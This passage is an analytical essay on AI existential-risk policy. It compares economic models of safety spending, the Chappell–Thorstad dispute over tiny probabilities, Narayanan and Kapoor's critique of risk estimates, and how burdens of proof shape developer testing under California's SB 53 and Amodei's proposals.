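Economists and philosophers have tried to do the calculation with real units instead of invented ones. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person.

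In his baseline case, a one-time 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

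Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, such as a risk drawn from between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. If spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best level is zero, even though the risk is still 1% and extinction is just as bad. An argument for spending therefore has to show how much the money would reduce the risk, as well as how likely and how bad extinction is.

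Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether to develop transformative AI at all. They imagine a benevolent planner who is moderately averse to risk, discounts the future at 3% a year and expects AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year. If the only danger were a one-time chance of extinction when AI took over, the planner should go ahead only if that chance was below 0.28%. If nobody could stop AI, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk were near the low end of AI experts' estimates. But the planner would be paying for complete safety, which nobody knows how to supply, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety work could be worth rather than a sensible budget for it.

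Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a startlingly different answer. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and points out that without superintelligence they will all die anyway. He gives them an average of 40 more years. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, would raise their life expectancy if:

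(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. He isn't saying that a risk that high would be acceptable. When he allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is often a few years, though it's longer if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the delay, and so does assuming that people value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. In many of his later models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

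He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers, or enforcement might require an oppressive system of control. These risks belong in the cost of restrictions too, along with lost or delayed medical advances.

The limits of 0.28% and 97% are almost 350 times apart. Evidence about AI doesn't explain the gap, because neither calculation assumes a probability of catastrophe. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counts as a benefit. Growiec and Prettner count faster growth, while Bostrom, who thinks of people as patients, counts centuries of extra life. Jones reports that in his earlier work, fairly large risks also became worth taking once he assumed that AI would reduce mortality. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could therefore each think the other had the burden of proof.

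The most obvious objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic said that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems and would end up lending vague support to acceleration. The reply was that the paper examines one moral stance, which may be part of a more plausible view, and that Bostrom wouldn't endorse that stance all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the paper's accelerationism abhorrent, even though at 58 he stands to gain from faster medical progress.

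### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Including future generations causes a different problem. As *M* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so a big enough catastrophe could justify almost any sacrifice on almost no evidence. The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad argued about this in late 2025 as part of a debate over longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a leading moral priority. AI was only one of their cases.

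Thorstad had argued that the case for preventing extinction depends on a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that only to five. Preventing extinction now is astronomically valuable only if later centuries are much safer, and Thorstad thought they probably would not be.

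Chappell (2025) replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a high-stakes scenario can't be ruled out just because it is probably false. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory on which some project is worth 1 unit, and give 1% to a theory on which it is worth a million. The project's expected value is about 10,000 units, nearly all of which comes from the theory you think is wrong. Chappell says that anyone who wants to rule out high stakes must show that the scenario behind them is vanishingly unlikely, unless an equally weighty possibility on the other side cancels it out.

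He had made a similar argument in an earlier essay for people who are agnostic about existential risk. He argued that they should spread their confidence over several ways of estimating the risk, and that since some of these give alarming answers, the overall figure can't reasonably be negligible. He leaned towards about 1% this century from all causes, which he thought justified serious spending, though nothing close to 99.9% of the world's resources.

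Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. A critic says that a claim is implausible and lacks evidence, and the defender, without offering more evidence, gives it a probability of 1% and carries on. But anyone can play what Thorstad calls the naming game. His example is the "time of carols", in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. This would be appalling, but nobody should plan for it, and Thorstad would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

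He also has an argument that tiny probabilities are normal. There are countless detailed stories about the long-run future, and most of them are incompatible with each other, so most must have very low probabilities. The time of perils combines several strong claims:

- The risk of extinction is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
- It will fall within a few centuries, by a factor of 10,000 or more.
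- It will then stay low for a million years or longer.

Thorstad concludes that the default probability for a claim like this is negligible, and that its defenders need to argue for anything higher. He adds that a case for action becomes much less likely to hold when it relies on several such claims. If it rests on five independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that all five are true is one in ten billion.

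Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. His post was about how expected value works, and the 1% was an illustration for readers who found it reasonable. He also objected to the default itself, because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, such as that humans won't settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. He says that treating your own prior as correct until the other side produces extensive argument is "just stacking the deck".

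Both seem partly right. Thorstad's mathematical point shows that most detailed stories about the future are improbable, but it doesn't identify which ones, and a broad claim covers many detailed stories. As one commenter pointed out, "risk is high and later becomes low" could come true in many ways, and people will be trying to make it come true, whereas hardly anybody wants the time of carols. These are good reasons to rank the first far above the second, but they don't justify a figure of 1%.

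Intuitions about overconfidence don't settle the question either. Another commenter argued that anyone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance must also be almost certain that humanity won't go extinct in some particular distant century, which looks just as overconfident as dismissing the time of perils. The commenter later withdrew this argument after working out that the risk could decline quite gradually and still leave an enormous expected future.

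The burden of proof returns in this exchange as a dispute about priors. Thorstad gives strong claims a trivial probability until somebody argues for them. Chappell objects to this, but his own rule puts a heavy burden on sceptics, who must prove that a credible scenario is vanishingly unlikely. He asked in the thread whether either side had a special burden of proof and said he thought Thorstad was wrong about it, but he postponed the argument.

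Neither has a complete answer to the problem of tiny probabilities. If a stranger promises to save a trillion trillion lives in return for your wallet, Chappell would assign the promise a vanishingly low probability. Others would ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but proposed cut-offs differ widely. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested about one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton more recently proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

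The case for reducing AI risk doesn't have to depend on counting future people. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, have suggested that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, that is 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. American agencies will pay up to about $10 million to save a life, so the spending would be a bargain even if the true chance were a hundred times lower.

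## What an assigned burden does that probabilities and stakes may not

Calculations of expected loss need a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction is good enough for a government to act on. If they are right, people who want to restrict AI development have a burden of proof that they can't meet by citing such an estimate.

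### Numbers with little behind them

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because nothing like it has happened. A good theory can sometimes make up for the lack of one. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating how much dust a big one would throw up. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no comparable theory for AI, since the risk depends on future technology and how people govern it.

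That leaves trusting forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks ten-thousandfold for a whole career without anyone noticing.

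The exercise they rate most highly is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with good records on shorter-range questions, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A follow-up study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

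Gaps like these change a decision only if the decision threshold falls inside them. In the earlier example, failing to act against a real danger would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the threshold was about 0.1% for a reporting duty and 9.1% for a ban on training. Suppose a third measure, a six-month delay before releasing new models, would cause a loss of 10 units if it proved unnecessary. Its threshold would be about 1%.

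| Estimate of the risk | Reporting duty (0.1%) | Delay (1%) | Ban (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, lower quartile: 0.25% | Yes | No | No |
| Superforecasters, median: 0.38% | Yes | No | No |
| AI experts, median: 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI experts, upper quartile: 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two medians lead to different decisions only about the delay. The AI experts differ more among themselves than from the superforecasters, since at least a quarter of them gave a figure high enough to justify the ban and at least a quarter gave one too low to justify even the delay. The costs are invented, so these results don't support any particular policy. But an estimate that can't settle whether to impose a ban might still be adequate for deciding on a reporting duty.

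Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. It seems they should, because a policy chosen for being worthwhile at 0% could be far too weak at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented.

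Bayesians reply that a decision relies on a probability even when the decision-maker refuses to use one. A government that rejects a ban with a threshold of 9.1% is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never written down a figure. A poorly grounded estimate also need not be low. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. One has a model number, so you can ring the manufacturer and ask about it, and the other has no markings. You will probably find out that the first machine doesn't pay, while your estimate for the second stays at 10%. You should then prefer the second machine, although you have learned nothing about it.

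By the same reasoning, people might sensibly worry more about AI than about climate change partly because AI is harder to study. They should also expect that better evidence, if it ever came, would probably reassure them. The weak point is the starting figure of 10%. A commenter calculated that if 99 in 100 risks that sound alarming at first each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the remaining one is certain to kill everyone, the starting figure should be about 2%.

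Newer forecasts suggest that part of the estimate could be better grounded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2022 because they cover a smaller disaster than extinction. But they imply that the estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones and build a meaningful record of doing so.

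### When the experts disagree

Pigliucci and Boudry recommend taking priors from expert agreement. This works well for climate change, but there is no such agreement about AI. They say the burden in the climate debate was once on scientists who thought humans were warming the planet, then moved to the sceptics as evidence accumulated, and that the wording of successive reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reflects the shift.

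They also have a rule for deciding who counts as an expert. It excludes ufologists, who agree that aliens visit the Earth but haven't convinced other scientists that they have any expertise. The rule can't settle the dispute about AI, since the people who gave 0.25% and those who gave 12% were all in the tournament as AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, on the grounds that trained forecasters have generally done better than specialists. By their own argument, though, nobody has shown any skill at forecasting this risk.

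Part of the remedy still works, because experts can disagree about the exact number and still agree about which side of the threshold it falls on. At least three-quarters of the AI experts gave 0.25% or more, which is enough for the reporting duty in the table. Even this is not quite a consensus, as at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

### Justifying coercion

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it shouldn't rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation. In a footnote, they conclude that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric, so people who use high risk estimates to justify restrictions have to defend those estimates.

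This burden doesn't come from a low prior. Suppose an official has correctly worked out that the risk is 20% but cannot explain the reasoning to anyone. Banning training would minimize expected loss, but Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would still forbid the ban.

The asymmetry also affects which evidence they examine. They discuss several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate it, partly because the burden of proof is on the people calling for restrictions. That may be a reasonable way to audit an argument for a ban, but anyone estimating the risk would need to look for errors in both directions.

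A Bayesian could try to count a breach of the duty to justify coercion as another harm. Suppose that restricting people without a justification they could accept is a wrong worth 100 units. The government would commit this wrong by imposing the ban whether or not the danger was real, so the ban's threshold rises from 9.1% to about 18%. The official with the private 20% estimate could still go ahead. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the threshold would fall to about 2%, so large enough stakes would always outweigh the wrong. A true constraint would hold however large the stakes were. The criminal standard of proof is closer to one, because courts keep it the same whatever the consequences.

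Narayanan and Kapoor's own version looks more like a cost than a constraint. They say it matters less whether every reasonable person is satisfied when a policy has lower stakes. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list three features that raise the bar for justifying a policy:

- It restricts people because of harms that officials expect, rather than harms that have happened.
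- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a policy has, the higher the bar. The decision threshold similarly rises with the cost of the policy. Their historical example fits too. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read everybody's private messages. It later gave up these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An official estimating the cost of the controls at the time would probably have left out most of these later uses. This is a good reason to suspect that estimates of *F* for a new technology are too low.

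Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend resilience instead of drastic restrictions. Resilience means helping society withstand attacks and recover from them, for example by protecting hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their recommendation doesn't assume that AI will stay weak. Resilience helps whatever the probability of an attack, so it needs less justification than restrictions do. It is probably better suited to criminals using AI than to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

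People exposed to the risk could ask for a justification as well. A company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on everyone else. A government that allows this relies on the belief that the risk is small, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein 2026) argues that American states have a moral duty to protect their citizens from AI if Congress doesn't act.

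Suppose reasonable estimates run from 0.25% to 12%. The companies can insist that the government use the lowest, and the people at risk can insist on the highest. Either figure justifies the reporting duty, so the government can give both groups a reason they should accept. It can't do that for the ban, because the threshold lies between the two figures, so it will override somebody's reasonable belief whether or not it imposes the ban.

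Favouring the companies in that case requires a further principle, such as that it is worse for a state to forbid something than to fail to prevent harm. Many people accept some version of this. But most also think the state may stop one person from endangering another, so the principle doesn't obviously protect a developer whose product might kill other people.

### Who has to go and look

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore explained the burden of proof with a story about an investment. A wants M to put money into A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if persuaded that the property will be profitable. If M stays in doubt, B wins even if B says nothing, so A bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. Staying silent is still somewhat risky for B, because B doesn't know how little it might take to persuade M.

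Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno use the story in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* to answer Hahn and Oaksford, who objected to borrowing the burden of proof from law. In Walton and Macagno's continuation of the conversation, A says an expert town planner expects property values to rise, B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A replies that many other experts agree. They say A has a global burden to persuade M throughout, while the local burden of answering the latest point keeps moving. They think both kinds exist in ordinary arguments as well as in court.

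They concede that this doesn't apply to every conversation. People negotiating a price have no global burden, and neither do people who are still working out what their options are. Much of the debate about AI policy is still about what the options are. Until somebody proposes a particular measure, there is little for anyone to have the burden of proving.

A Bayesian can explain much of Wigmore's story. M keeps the money unless a profit is probable enough, so A's burden follows from M's prior and decision threshold. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* presents a formal model in which assigning a burden settles disputes that the arguments alone leave undecided. A decision threshold also settles them, because almost any probability falls above or below it.

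The threshold doesn't explain where M's evidence comes from. A and B supply it, and each wants a particular outcome. A looks for a town planner because A will lose if nobody finds one.

For example, suppose a company that cares only about money has a system with a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would earn the company $100 million. For $1 million, the company could run the earlier test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, which would give a clean result 78% of the time. An outside group without access to the model would have to spend $20 million to learn as much.

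If the company can release the system unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, it has no reason to test, because testing would cost it $1 million and create a 22% chance of losing the $100 million. The outside group can't afford the test either, so nobody runs it and the risk stays at 20%. If the company can release the system only after a clean result, testing is worth about $77 million to it, and a system that passes has a risk of 2.6%. The prior, the stakes and the test are the same under both rules, but the test is run only under the second.

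The rule also changes what people can infer when a company publishes no test results. Under the first rule, any company would do this. Under the second, the company has probably tested its system and disliked the result, because it would have published a clean result.

This is the case for assigning the duty to produce evidence to whoever can get it most cheaply, which for AI is usually the developer. But the developer can also choose which results to publish. If the test's errors were independent and the developer ran it ten times and published only the best result, a dangerous system would have a 65% chance of passing at least once. The probability that a system with a published pass is dangerous would then be 14% instead of 2.6%. A sensible rule would require the developer to disclose every result or let an outsider run the test.

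A burden of proof can also stop people from building harmless systems. A small developer whose system would earn $1 million wouldn't spend $1 million on a test the system might fail.

### Two rules for developers

California's SB 53, the narrower bill that Dean Ball supported, took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they deal with various risks. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. The law also requires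 reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million.

These are burdens of production, so none of them requires a company to persuade California that a model is safe. If officials read everything and are still in doubt, the company can release the model, so unresolved doubt favors the company over the people who fear the model. The state would presumably also have to prove any violation, as claimants in civil cases usually do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

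The duty to summarise "any" internal assessment could discourage a company from making one. The framework counters this by binding the company to carry out the assessments it promises there, but the company writes the framework itself.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cold reception outside Anthropic.

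Outside testing would make it harder for companies to publish only their best results. It is less clear who would bear the burden of persuasion. With a power to block training, unlike a licence, training goes ahead unless the government steps in, so doubt would favour the company unless the law told officials to block training whenever they were unsure. But under the waiting period, the company has to wait however good its evidence is. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence is the clearest contrast with both SB 53 and Amodei's plan, because it would bar developers from building superintelligence for as long as scientists remained in doubt.

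### Choosing the rule by its expected cost

The Bayesian reply is that legislators can choose a burden of proof the way they choose anything else. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system like the one in the example would do $300 million of harm, and that releasing a harmless one is worth the $100 million it earns. Letting companies release systems untested would then be worth an average of $20 million per system. Requiring a clean test result would be worth $69 million, after accounting for the test's cost and errors. The legislature should therefore require the test, and it needs only probabilities and costs to work that out.

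The analysis does, however, also need probabilities for how companies will respond to the rule. Amodei objects to people who treat AI risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. A company that expects a demanding test will probably build its system more carefully, so the 20% risk might fall. People therefore can't always agree on the risk first and then work out the burden of proof from it.

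The rule can also conflict with the expected-cost calculation in a particular case. Suppose a company submits an untested system and refuses to test it. If the regulator can only approve the system or block it permanently, approving it is worth $20 million on average and blocking it is worth nothing. A regulator who decided each case by expected cost would approve it. Other companies would notice and stop testing, and the average value of a system would drop from $69 million to $20 million. To get the benefit of the rule, the regulator has to block the untested system even though approving it has the higher expected value in that case.

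With extinction at stake, a 20% risk would be reason enough to block the system, so the regulator wouldn't be tempted to approve it. The regulator would be tempted when the estimated risk is small and the system looks very valuable, which is how developers are likely to describe the systems they want to release.
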